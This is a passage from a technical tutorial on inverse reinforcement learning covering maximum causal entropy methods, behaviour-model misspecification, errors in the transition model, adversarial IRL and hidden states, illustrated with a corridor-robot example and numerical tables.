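π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Ordinary planning uses the same equations, except that V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smooth version of that maximum. For two actions worth 1 and 0 it gives 1.31, and for 10 and 0 it gives 10.00005. The last line is a softmax like the one in the first section, but with a different Q. The earlier Q is calculated as if the expert will act optimally after the current step, while this one includes the randomness in the expert's future actions and the bonus for it.

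What remains is to choose θ. Since the policy already maximises L, a small change in θ affects L only through the penalty term, so the gradient is the model's feature expectation minus the expert's. The method lowers L by moving against this gradient:

θ ← θ + (step size) · ( expert's feature expectation − model's feature expectation )

This is the adjustment rule of the fitting loop described earlier, with the soft value recursion as the planning step.

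Gleave and Toyer also derive the rule from maximum likelihood, by changing θ in the direction that makes the expert's actions more likely under the softmax policy. This derivation also covers rewards that are not linear in the features, such as neural networks, where the feature-matching argument no longer applies. The two derivations agree exactly only if the transitions in the demonstrations occur as often as T predicts. In a noisy environment, a small set of demonstrations may not match T, because the wheels may happen to slip more or less often than usual.

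### The corridor again

When the only feature is the number of steps before the star, both softmax models predict an average run length for each weight. The figures below are calculated for the corridor with the camera, with no discounting and a temperature of 1.

| Penalty per step | Softmax with optimal Q* | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 34.4 |
| 0.69 | 2.39 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.55 |
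| 1.3 | 1.92 | 2.09 |

To match a driver who averages 2.10 steps, the causal model therefore needs a penalty of about 1.3 instead of 1. The recovered reward depends on which behaviour model is used, even when both models reproduce the same average.

The first row looks odd because, with no penalty, the causal model predicts a driver who steers away from the star. This happens because the entropy bonus accumulates until the run ends. A penalty of 0.69 cancels the bonus for a fair coin toss, and only a higher penalty makes the star attractive. Padding every run to the same length, with both buttons still available after the star, removes this effect.

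Gleave and Toyer recommend fixed-length runs for comparing algorithms. Implementations often set the reward to zero after a run ends, and some network designs force the learned reward to be always positive or always negative before then. An algorithm can then appear to solve a task whatever it has learned, because a reward that is always negative drives the agent to end the run.

### Why the entropy has to be causal

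Ziebart's earlier method, maximum entropy IRL, maximises the entropy of whole runs. That total has two parts:

entropy of runs = entropy of the transitions + causal entropy

A policy can raise the first part by choosing actions with unpredictable results. If transitions are deterministic, the first part is zero and the two methods agree. Each possible run then has a probability proportional to exp(return), which is much simpler than the recursion. It is tempting to keep this formula in a noisy environment and multiply in the transition probabilities:

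p(run) ∝ exp(return) · Πₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a route that passes through one intermediate state and always reaches a goal worth +1. It can also try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. If there is no discounting and the agent receives rewards only on arriving at the goal or the −100 state, the older model weights the three possible runs as follows.

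| Run | Transition probability | Return | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure route | 1 | +1 | e¹ = 2.718 |
| Shortcut, reaches the goal | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 · e¹ = 1.359 |
| Shortcut, fails | 0.5 | −100 | 0.5 · e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The weights sum to 4.077, so the shortcut has a probability of 1.359 / 4.077 = 1/3. Yet its expected return is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−100) = −49.5, compared with +1 for the sure route.

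The causal model takes that average before it applies the exponential. The intermediate state offers only one action, so Q is 1 for the sure route and −49.5 for the shortcut:

π(shortcut) = e⁻⁴⁹·⁵ / (e¹ + e⁻⁴⁹·⁵) ≈ e⁻⁵⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²²

The older formula goes wrong because it treats the shortcut's outcome as something the agent can choose. Both shortcut runs begin with the same action, and the environment makes them equally likely, but the formula makes the successful run about 10⁴⁴ times more likely than the failed one. The failure therefore has almost no effect on the shortcut's probability, which would stay at 1/3 even if the penalty rose from 100 to a million. Discounting can make the error larger, because the sure route reaches the goal one step later. Below a discount factor of about 0.31, the formula gives the shortcut a higher probability than the sure route.

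The error carries over into the fitted reward. If an expert takes the sure route in all 100 runs, the older model gives this record a probability of (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, under the true reward. Increasing the penalty for failure cannot raise that probability. The fit can improve only by distorting another part of the reward, for example by rewarding the intermediate state for its own sake. If a reckless expert instead takes the shortcut in a third of runs, the older model fits this perfectly with a penalty of 100. The causal model fits it with a penalty of only 0.39, which is a sensible estimate for someone who gambles that often.

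Maximum entropy IRL is therefore safe to use only when the results of actions are nearly certain. Several methods that don't use a transition model, discussed in the next section, rely on the same assumption.

### Temperature

The derivation gave the entropy bonus a weight of 1. A general temperature β multiplies the bonus, which changes two lines of the recursion:

V(s) = β log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) / β )

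π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

A β near zero again gives the deterministic optimal policy (if no two actions tie), and a very large β makes all actions about equally likely. In the causal fit above, with a penalty of 1.3, the driver presses the wrong button 12 per cent of the time in square 2 and 30 per cent of the time in squares 1 and 4. These figures are close to those for the earlier softmax.

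Demonstrations do not determine the temperature and the size of the reward separately. Doubling both leaves every action probability unchanged, so most methods fix the temperature β at 1 and scale the reward weights to match. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to bound the harm from assuming the wrong temperature. If the learner assumes β and the expert's temperature is βₑ, the expert behaves exactly like one with temperature β and a reward multiplied by β/βₑ. The expert's loss under the assumed model is then at most a constant times (β/βₑ − 1)², so a ratio that is off by 10 per cent causes little loss. The result does not cover a deterministic expert, whose temperature is zero. The same problem arose with the flawless driver, whose fitted weight fell without limit.

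A wrong scale does no harm if the machine plans the best actions for the fitted reward, because doubling a reward does not change which actions are best. The scale does matter if the designer combines the reward with another cost in fixed units, such as the price of electricity, or if the machine runs the softmax policy at a temperature chosen separately.

### Unseen payoffs instead of mistakes

Economists derived the same formula from a different account of behaviour. In John Rust's 1987 model, every action at each step carries a small extra payoff ε(a), called a *shock*, which the agent sees and the observer does not. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Its choices are therefore deterministic and free of error, but they look random to the observer.

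The softmax follows if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. With mean zero and scale β, Rawat and Rust give the expected payoff of the best action as

E[ maxₐ ( Q(s, a) + ε(a) ) ] = β log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) / β )

This is the soft value again, and the probability that action a has the highest total payoff is the softmax. Given that the agent chose action a, the expected shock, or hidden payoff, is −β log π(a | s), so rarer choices imply larger shocks. In square 2, the fitted policy gives WEST a probability of 12 per cent, and the expected shock when the driver presses it is 2.1. For EAST it is 0.13. The average of these expected shocks over the agent's choices equals the entropy bonus.

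Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, prove that Rust's estimation method and maximum causal entropy IRL are equivalent when the reward is linear in the features. The two methods have the same policy and the same gradient, so no amount of demonstration data can favour one method's interpretation of the behaviour over the other's.

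Rawat and Rust find the economic reading more natural, since it is unclear why people would value randomness for its own sake. One alternative treats entropy as the effort of gathering information about the options, but they note that this result covers only a single decision, not a sequence. When an operator carelessly presses the wrong button, plain error seems at least as plausible an explanation as a hidden payoff.

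What the robot needs depends on why the driver sometimes goes WEST. If the driver is avoiding a puddle that nobody recorded, a robot that goes WEST at random 12 per cent of the time gets no benefit, because its detours will not coincide with the puddles. It needs a puddle sensor, which would not help if the driver's detours were just mistakes.

The shock model also makes strong assumptions about what the observer cannot see. It assumes that shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent over time. Rawat and Rust call both assumptions restrictive and say that economists adopt them largely to keep the computation manageable. A puddle that stays for a whole run breaks the independence assumption. If the driver presses WEST on five successive visits to square 2, the model treats this as five separate coincidences, with a combined probability of about 3 in 100,000. Normally distributed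 or persistent shocks are possible, but they require simulation instead of the simple formulas.

### Rewards that fit only one slip rate

Even with the right behaviour model and unlimited data, the fit leaves part of the reward open. The softmax reveals only differences between the Q values of actions in the same state. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s), which simply favours whatever the expert usually does, reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly. More generally, for any function h of the state, the reward

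r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

predicts the same behaviour as r.

Random transitions make this a practical problem because the added term contains the old transition probabilities. If the robot moves to a smoother floor and T changes, two rewards that fitted the driver equally well can lead to different optimal actions. Gleave and Toyer show that a term written with the state the agent actually reaches, γh(s′) − h(s), leaves the optimal actions unchanged under any transition probabilities. The problem arises when the term is averaged over next states in advance, which can happen unnoticed when the reward is defined on states and actions.

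A designer who expects the slip rate to change can limit the reward to features that are meaningful on their own, such as being on the star. Demonstrations under different conditions also help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward up to a constant.

### When the expert's deviations are systematic

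The softmax models deviations from the best action as random, with those that lose a lot of reward being rare. Suppose the driver wrongly believes the WEST button is broken and always presses EAST. Runs then average 4.53 steps, compared with 4 for pressing at random. Under the softmax with Q*, a driver who dislikes steps should average fewer than 4, so no step penalty can produce the observed average. Feature matching therefore gives each step a slightly positive reward, and a robot that plans with this reward stays away from the star.

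The causal model's penalty of 0.65 has the right sign only because of the bonus for longer runs. With runs padded to a long fixed length, the model also rewards steps. More detailed features would not fix the problem. This driver spends 74 per cent of all steps in square 4, so a fit with one feature per square would make square 4 look rewarding. Kim and colleagues describe a general tendency of likelihood methods to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, whether or not it is optimal.

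The size of such errors depends on what the designer needs from the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares behaviour models by how far the real expert can depart from them before the inferred reward becomes wrong. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no departure. The softmax with Q* tolerates many kinds if the designer only needs the reward's optimal policies, and the causal entropy model falls between the two. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the reward must rank all policies correctly, the softmax tolerates only a wrong temperature. The case for the causal entropy model therefore rests more on how well it handles noisy transitions and how easily it can be fitted than on its tolerance of experts who depart from it.

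*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that very mild errors in the behaviour model can cause very large errors in the reward. These are worst-case results, but simulations suggest that the problem is also common. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares rewards inferred with the correct model of a person's irrationality to rewards inferred with a softmax. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than any difference between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. The softmax can fit this behaviour only if the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one.

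People have biases of this kind, and the softmax is not really a model of limited ability. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that someone who followed it perfectly would have to know the exact value of every action. Apparent deviations can also come from incomplete data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) notes that a clinician's good decision can look like an error if the data omit something the clinician saw. The section on hidden information covers this problem.

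Systematic deviations can sometimes help IRL. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked some participants to complete a grid task and others to show a partner how to do it. The second group took detours, walked over several kinds of safe tile and sometimes looped back and forth between them. Their paths were less efficient, but a standard IRL algorithm learned the reward better from them because the detours revealed which tiles were safe. The study assumed that moves always worked. If moves had random effects, deliberate detours would be harder to distinguish from accidental ones.

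One remedy is to model the particular bias. For example, inverse rational control could attribute the always-EAST driver's presses to the mistaken belief about the WEST button. But the designer has to know what kind of bias to look for. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that one generally cannot infer both the reward and the behaviour model from behaviour alone. Its method learns the link between behaviour and reward from data, without assuming a particular form of irrationality.

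Kim and colleagues loosen the inequalities of 2000 instead of modeling the errors. For each demonstrator, the designer sets a maximum shortfall in return, and the method keeps every reward under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. They also prove that likelihood fitting can fail where this method works. They construct datasets in which the demonstrations, taken together, are arbitrarily close to optimal, yet maximum entropy IRL with a separate temperature for each demonstrator still returns a reward that is wrong by a fixed amount. Their experiments in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model agree with the theory.

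In the corridor, this approach handles the driver who always presses EAST. The driver falls 2.96 short of the best policy under the correct reward of −1 per step, and about 69 short under the reversed reward of +1 per step. Any stated limit on the shortfall between these two values keeps the correct reward and rejects the reversed one. The limit must not be lower than the driver's actual shortfall, since a limit of 2 would exclude the correct reward as well. The method also cannot reject a reward of zero everywhere, so the designer still needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

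Before choosing a remedy, a designer can check whether the deviations look random by comparing the fitted and observed action frequencies in each state. The softmax predicts some errors in every square, and fewer where errors lose more reward. If a driver is perfect in squares 1 and 2 but wrong every time in square 4, a handful of runs will show that the errors don't fit this pattern, even if the average number of steps matches the model's exactly.

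## Getting a transition model that is accurate enough

The methods in the previous section assume that the transition model T is known, but the designer often has to estimate it. Errors in T can change both the fitted reward and the policy the machine runs.

### Where the transition probabilities enter

IRL uses transition probabilities in three calculations. The learner needs them to value actions, through the term γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) in the soft value recursion. It needs them again to predict a candidate policy's feature expectation, because T determines how often the agent reaches each state. After fitting, the designer needs them to plan the deployed policy and estimate its return. (With hidden states they also enter the belief update, which the next section covers.)

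Suppose the learner assumes the corridor robot's wheels never slip, when they slip 10 per cent of the time. The fallible driver with the camera averages 2.10 steps. Slips cause some of those steps, but the learner attributes them all to wrong presses. With the softmax based on Q* and feature matching, it fits a penalty of 0.68 per step instead of 1. If it fits the recorded button presses by maximum likelihood, it gets about 0.9. The maximum likelihood fit uses only the presses in squares the driver visited and doesn't have to predict the visits, so the wrong slip rate affects only the action values. The planned policy is the same either way, but the learner expects it to take 1.33 steps per run and it takes 1.56.

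The three calculations don't have to use the same transition model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) separates the real transition probabilities from the expert's beliefs about them. The expert chooses actions based on those beliefs, so they should be used to value actions. The real probabilities determine where the agent ends up, so they should be used for the feature averages and the final plan. For the driver who wrongly thinks the WEST button is broken, the model used to value actions should have a WEST button that does nothing.

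### How one-step errors add up

Let ε be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the true model T and the estimate T̂ assign to any set of next states. This is the *total variation distance*. If the wheels slip 10 per cent of the time and T̂ gives a slip probability of 9 per cent, ε is 0.01.

Take a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and R_max, and let Δ be the largest gap between the policy's value under T and under T̂. Then

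Δ ≤ γ ε R_max / (1 − γ) + γ Δ

In the first term, the two models disagree about the next state with probability at most ε, and the values of two states differ by at most R_max / (1 − γ). The second term is the gap that remains from the next state onwards. Solving for Δ gives the standard bound:

Δ ≤ γ ε R_max / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1 / (1 − γ) appears because a mispredicted transition can affect every later reward, and the other because the models can differ at every step. With ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the bound is 0.9 out of a maximum of 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, it is 99 out of a maximum of 100, which is too loose to be much use to the designer. A policy planned with T̂ can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, because the values computed with T̂ may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one.

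This bound is a worst case, and many errors do no harm (the wrong slip rate above changed none of the planned actions). But the bound assumes that the reward is correct. In IRL the learner infers the reward using T̂, and a small error in T̂ about a rare event can then do much more damage.

### A rare failure and the inferred reward

An expert can take a safe route worth 0.9, or a shortcut that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise loses L. The expert takes the safe route. If the expert maximises expected return, then 0.9 is at least p − (1 − p)L, which means

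L ≥ (p − 0.9) / (1 − p)

| Success rate the learner assumes | What the choice implies about L |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Nothing |
| 0.95 | At least 1 |
| 0.99 | At least 9 |
| 0.999 | At least 99 |
| 1 | No loss explains the choice |

From the second row to the third, the assumed probability changes by 0.04 and the inferred loss grows ninefold. Near p = 0.99, an error of 0.1 percentage points in p changes the limit by about 1.

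A learner that overestimates p also overestimates L, the loss from failure, and the machine becomes too cautious elsewhere. Underestimating p is more dangerous, even though it may sound prudent, because the learner then attributes too much of the expert's caution to the chance of failure and sets L too low. Suppose the true values are p = 0.99 and L = 12, but the learner assumes p = 0.95 and settles on L = 1. The machine later meets a different shortcut that works 90 per cent of the time, next to a safe route worth 0.5. It values the shortcut at 0.8 and takes it, though the true value is −0.3.

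A test in the original place would not catch either mistake, because the wrong model and the wrong reward offset each other there, and the safe route still looks at least as good as the shortcut.

### Where the model can come from

| Source of the model | What it requires | What it reveals about the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Known simulator | A simulator that includes the failure | p |
| Demonstrations | No extra data | Nothing, if the expert never takes it |
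| Separate exploration | Many attempts, some of which fail | p, with a margin of error |
| Joint estimation of reward and dynamics | Varied choices that share the same unknowns | Combinations of p and L |
| Inference of the expert's beliefs | Several tasks with known rewards | The p that the expert believes in |

A simulator is the easiest option if a good one exists. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) presents a method that needs no equations for the dynamics, only a program that returns the next state. The method tries many short sequences of controls from each state along a run, so the program must be able to restart from any of those states. It represents random effects as Gaussian noise on the controls, so the machine executes something close to the command. This noise suits small disturbances better than a shortcut that either works or fails. The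 paper derives the method for dynamics that are deterministic apart from this noise and covers the stochastic case in an appendix.

Without a simulator, the learner can estimate transition probabilities from the demonstrations by dividing the number of times action a in state s led to s′ by the number of times the expert took a in s. This provides no estimate for actions the expert never took. A common fix is to add a few imaginary observations spread evenly over the possible next states. For an untried shortcut with two possible outcomes, this gives p = 0.5, and the learner then can't infer anything about L from the expert's refusal to take the shortcut.

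The learner could instead assume that untried places behave like familiar ones, which can be worse. In *Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Herman (2020) gives the example of a user who shows a household robot the way to the couch. The user steers around the carpet because the robot moves slowly on it. The robot has no data from the carpet, so it assumes the carpet is like the rest of the floor and infers that the user likes it to drive close to the walls and windows.

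Exploration fills such gaps, but estimating how often rare failures happen takes many attempts. Ruling out a 5 per cent failure rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 attempts in a row without a failure, and ruling out 1 per cent takes 299. About 2,500 attempts, with about 25 failures, would measure a 1 per cent failure rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Even then, the lower limit on L ranges from 7.3 to 11.5 within one standard error of the estimate.

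A designer who can alter the environment may learn more from the expert than from extra attempts. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method for selecting the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates. In the offline variant, the designer fixes the sequence of conditions beforehand, which is useful when the expert's time is short. If the designer could set p for the shortcut, and the expert refused it at 0.97 but took it at 0.98, L would have to be between 2.3 and 4. The demonstrations would then limit L from above as well as from below, but the designer would have to know p accurately in each condition.

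### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

An expert's choices contain some information about the actions the expert avoids. Herman and colleagues use it by maximising the likelihood of the actions and the transitions together:

log-likelihood = Σ [ log π(a | s) + log T(s′ | s, a) ]

Counting estimates T from the observed transitions alone. The likelihood of the expert's actions also depends on T, because π is computed from values that depend on T. Changing the probabilities for an untried action therefore changes how well the model explains why the expert avoided it. To use both sources of information, the method starts from the counts, computes the soft values and their derivatives with respect to each reward weight and transition parameter, and adjusts all the weights and parameters together.

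Herman and colleagues tested learning the reward and dynamics jointly on a grid map made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, so the expert had to weigh short paths through the trees against longer ones around them. The joint method predicted the expert's behaviour better than maximum causal entropy IRL with a transition model estimated from counts, and its own transition model was closer to the true dynamics, especially when there were few demonstrations. It also did better when they transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second map. The test favoured the joint method because the simulated expert knew the true dynamics and followed exactly the softmax policy that the method assumes.

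Shared parameters probably helped too. The learner estimated one set of probabilities per action and type of terrain, so each step in the forest gave it data on the whole forest. A single isolated choice would not be enough to determine both p and L. In the shortcut example, p = 0.99 with L = 9 and p = 0.95 with L = 1 both make the shortcut worth 0.9, so the softmax predicts the same behaviour for both.

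### Inferring the expert's mistaken model

Herman and colleagues assume in their experiments that the expert's beliefs are correct. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, drop that assumption but start from training tasks with known rewards. The learner looks for the transition model under which the recorded actions would have been close to optimal, then uses that model to represent the expert's beliefs when inferring rewards in new tasks.

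One training task is not enough, because a model in which every action leads straight to the goal would fit any behaviour. Several tasks with different goals rule that model out. It also helps to limit the model to next states that the real dynamics can reach, as long as the expert's beliefs are not too far from the truth.

In a simulated grid world, maximum causal entropy IRL failed to recover the reward when it assumed that the user knew the real dynamics, but recovered it accurately when it used the estimates of the user's beliefs about the dynamics. A variant of Herman and colleagues' joint method, which estimated beliefs and reward at once, did better than random guessing but much worse than the two-stage approach.

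Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft using three engines. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A controller used the fitted beliefs to infer the movement each command was meant to produce, then issued the command that would actually produce it. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

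This is only indirect evidence that the fitted beliefs were right, because the controller also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might help any player. The belief models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and Reddy and colleagues say that larger ones would need better ways to rule out false explanations.

### Why adversarial methods lean on deterministic dynamics

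Adversarial methods do not estimate T. They train a *discriminator*, a network that learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, and turn its output into a reward. This training alternates with reinforcement learning, which trains the policy on that reward. The learner runs its policy in the environment or a simulator and records what happens, so it does not need to predict feature averages.

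Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the best-known version, AIRL, and report that its rewards held up much better than those of earlier methods when the dynamics changed. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its discriminator as

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / ( exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s) )

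f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the estimated reward, and h serves as a value function. If each action in a given state has only one possible result, f can equal the *advantage* of an action, which is the action's value minus the state's value. If results are random, the advantage depends on the average of h over the possible next states, but f includes only the value of h at the next state that occurred.

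The corridor shows the difference. Let each step have a reward of −1, with no discounting, and let h be the optimal value of each square, which is 0 at the star, −1.23 in square 2 and −2.35 in square 1. In square 2, pressing EAST scores 0.23 if the robot reaches the star and −2.11 if the wheels slip. Pressing WEST scores −2.11 if it works, but 0.23 if a slip carries the robot onto the star. The worse action can therefore get the higher score by luck. The advantages, which average over slips, are 0 for EAST and −1.88 for WEST.

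Reinforcement learning can average this luck out over enough runs, but the discriminator has a more basic problem. The wheels slip equally often for the expert and the learner, so once the square and the button are known, the next square doesn't help determine which of them pressed it. A correct discriminator would therefore not depend on the next square. But f does depend on it unless h is the same in every square the action can lead to, and a useful h differs between those squares. The conflict is worse when AIRL restricts g to the state alone to make the reward transferable, because then only h(s′) can distinguish EAST from WEST.

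In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, AIRL also starts from a likelihood written in the same form as the formula that overrated the risky shortcut in the previous section.

### Transition-aware reward shaping

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, put an estimated transition model back into the discriminator. They replace the sampled next state with an average:

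f(s, a, T) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) − φ(s)

With φ equal to the optimal values, EAST in square 2 now scores 0 and WEST scores −1.88, regardless of what the wheels do. The learner fits the transition model T to its own interactions with the environment, using an ensemble of seven neural networks that each predict a Gaussian distribution over next states. It also trains the policy on short runs simulated with the ensemble, in addition to its other training data.

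Their first theorem is that f and R have the same soft-optimal policy, which is the result from the previous section with φ in place of h. In the proof, adding φ(s) to the soft Q values for f gives values that satisfy the recursion for R. Since φ(s) shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, the softmax does not change. The result requires f and the planner to use the same T, so a designer who moves to a new environment should carry over R and recompute the other terms.

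A second theorem bounds the error that a wrong T̂ causes in the reward. For every reward that explains the expert under T, some reward explains the expert under T̂ and differs from it by at most

γ / (1 − γ) · |S| · ε · R_max

where |S| is the number of states. The bound is infinite for continuous tasks, which make up most of the experiments, although |S| could be replaced by 2, because the differences between two distributions add up to at most 2ε. A more serious gap is that Zhan and colleagues assume the model's error is small on average over the training data, while the bound needs it to be small for every action, including those that the data lack.

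The experiments tested the method on five simulated control tasks, with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 added to each step. The table gives the best scores for the three walking and running tasks. GAIL is an earlier adversarial imitation method, and DAC is a version of it that reuses past data.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | Transition-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
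| Hopper | 10 | 1,786 | 1,267 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,516 | 2,747 | 2,744 | 2,007 | 2,859 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 1,567 | 369 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 1,114 | 736 | 709 | 1,046 | 1,163 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 3,109 | 1,263 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 3,269 | 1,431 | 3,051 | 3,531 | 3,498 |

The new method's lead is largest with 10 demonstrations and mostly small with 1,000. It also needed only 1 million steps of interaction, compared with 10 million for GAIL and AIRL. On two Atari games, where the simulator sometimes repeats the previous action, it beat a version of AIRL adapted to images by 323 to 148 and by 14,400 to 1,200, but scored below the expert in both.

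It is less clear how much of this comes from averaging over next states. On Hopper with 1,000 demonstrations, the new reward scored 2,695 without simulated runs, well above DAC. But DAC's reward has no shaping term, and AIRL, which uses a single sampled next state, reached 2,744. The published tests do not include an otherwise identical learner that uses a sampled next state instead of the average, which would settle the question.

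The choice of Gaussian noise also favours the method, because its networks predict Gaussian noise. A network that predicts one Gaussian would place the outcome of the shortcut between success and failure, where the agent never ends up. A learned model can also hurt performance when the dynamics are complicated but not random. On HalfCheetah without noise, the method scored 6,510, while DAC scored 10,102. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors in the transition model.

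### Single predictions and offline data

Some recent methods still plan with one predicted next state. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, learn a reward for a planner that chooses a new short sequence of actions at every step. In their simulated driving task, the planner uses a simple vehicle model that leaves out slipping and suspension. After four demonstrations, it still performed much better than a GAIL policy from unfamiliar starting positions. Replanning probably helped, because the planner can correct a small error at the next step.

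Replanning does not help with a rare failure that ends the run. A planner that always predicts success on the shortcut values it at 1 and takes it, however large L is. Training can still make the planner avoid the shortcut by lowering the reward near it, but that reward would then compensate for the planner's flaw and might cause a better planner to choose badly.

Offline methods work from a fixed dataset and cannot explore. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues that fits a transition model by maximum likelihood, then fits the reward with a penalty that steers the planner away from situations the data do not cover. Its guarantee has the form

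(reward error)² ≤ (a term that shrinks as 1/√N) + (model error)

where N is the amount of data. More demonstrations reduce the first term, but the second remains if they never include the actions that matter. The guarantee also relies on linearity assumptions that neural networks do not meet. The penalty has a side effect, too. It keeps the machine off the untried shortcut, but it also accounts for the expert's refusal by itself, so the fit learns little about L.

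### Checking a model before using it

The designer should first check the data's coverage by counting how often each action appears in each kind of state, and should list the actions that the expert avoided although they look attractive. These actions provide the most information about the reward, but the model usually predicts their effects least accurately.

The next check is whether the predicted probabilities match outcomes in data kept out of the fit. Among cases where the model predicts about a 5 per cent chance of failure, about 5 per cent should have failed. Average accuracy is a poor guide, since a model that always predicts success on a shortcut with p = 0.95 is right 95 per cent of the time. Simulating whole runs then shows whether small errors accumulate. The corridor model without slips would fail this test, because it predicts runs that are too short.

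An ensemble of networks can help identify where a transition model is inaccurate. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which several networks each predict a distribution over next states and together give an estimate of uncertainty. Disagreement between the networks is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction about an action missing from that data.

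The most direct test is to refit the reward with each doubtful probability at both ends of its plausible range, then plan with each refitted reward in the environments where the machine will work. If the policy stays the same, the model is accurate enough, even if some of its probabilities are wrong. If the policy changes, the designer should measure the probability responsible before collecting more demonstrations, or consider a policy trained to withstand the error.

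## Fitting a reward when states are hidden or the expert sees more

A correct transition model is not enough if the expert, the machine and the learner see different things. Three situations need different treatment.

| Situation | In the corridor | Effect on the policy class |
|---|---|---|
| The expert and the machine share a partial view | The driver has only the star sensor | A deterministic policy with enough memory can reproduce what the expert does |
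| The expert sees more than the machine will | The driver has the overhead camera and the robot does not | The machine cannot reproduce the expert's choices and needs a plan of its own |
| The learner sees only part of the demonstrations | A wall hides square 4 from the recording | None, since the class depends on the machine's own sensors, but the fit must allow for the gaps |

A project can face more than one of these problems at once. For example, hospital records may omit something the doctors saw, and a system trained on those records may lack access to it too.

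### A deterministic expert who looks random

Suppose a hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The expert sees the bit and always chooses the action that matches it. The record leaves the bit out, so the expert seems to choose at random, taking action 1 in 70 per cent of situations that look identical.

A machine that cannot see the bit and copies these frequencies matches it with probability

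0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.58

If the machine always chooses 1, it matches the bit 70 per cent of the time. Unlike the expert's choices, the machine's random draws do not follow the bit, so they only add errors.

IRL can have the same problem. If the reward depends only on the action, the maximum causal entropy fit at temperature 1 gives action 1 a higher reward than action 0, by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A machine that samples its actions from the fitted softmax is right 58 per cent of the time, while one that always takes the action with the highest fitted reward is right 70 per cent of the time.

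Planning the best action works here only because both kinds of match are worth the same. Suppose matching a 1 earns 1 and matching a 0 earns 5. The expert still matches every time, so the record and the fitted reward stay the same, and the machine still always chooses 1. That earns 0.7 on average, while copying the frequencies would earn 0.94 and always choosing 0 would earn 1.5. The demonstrations don't show how much each kind of match is worth, because the expert never had to give up one to get the other.

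### When to reproduce the apparent randomness

If the bit changes independently before every decision, mixing the two actions cannot earn more on average than always taking the better one, so the machine should not reproduce the randomness.

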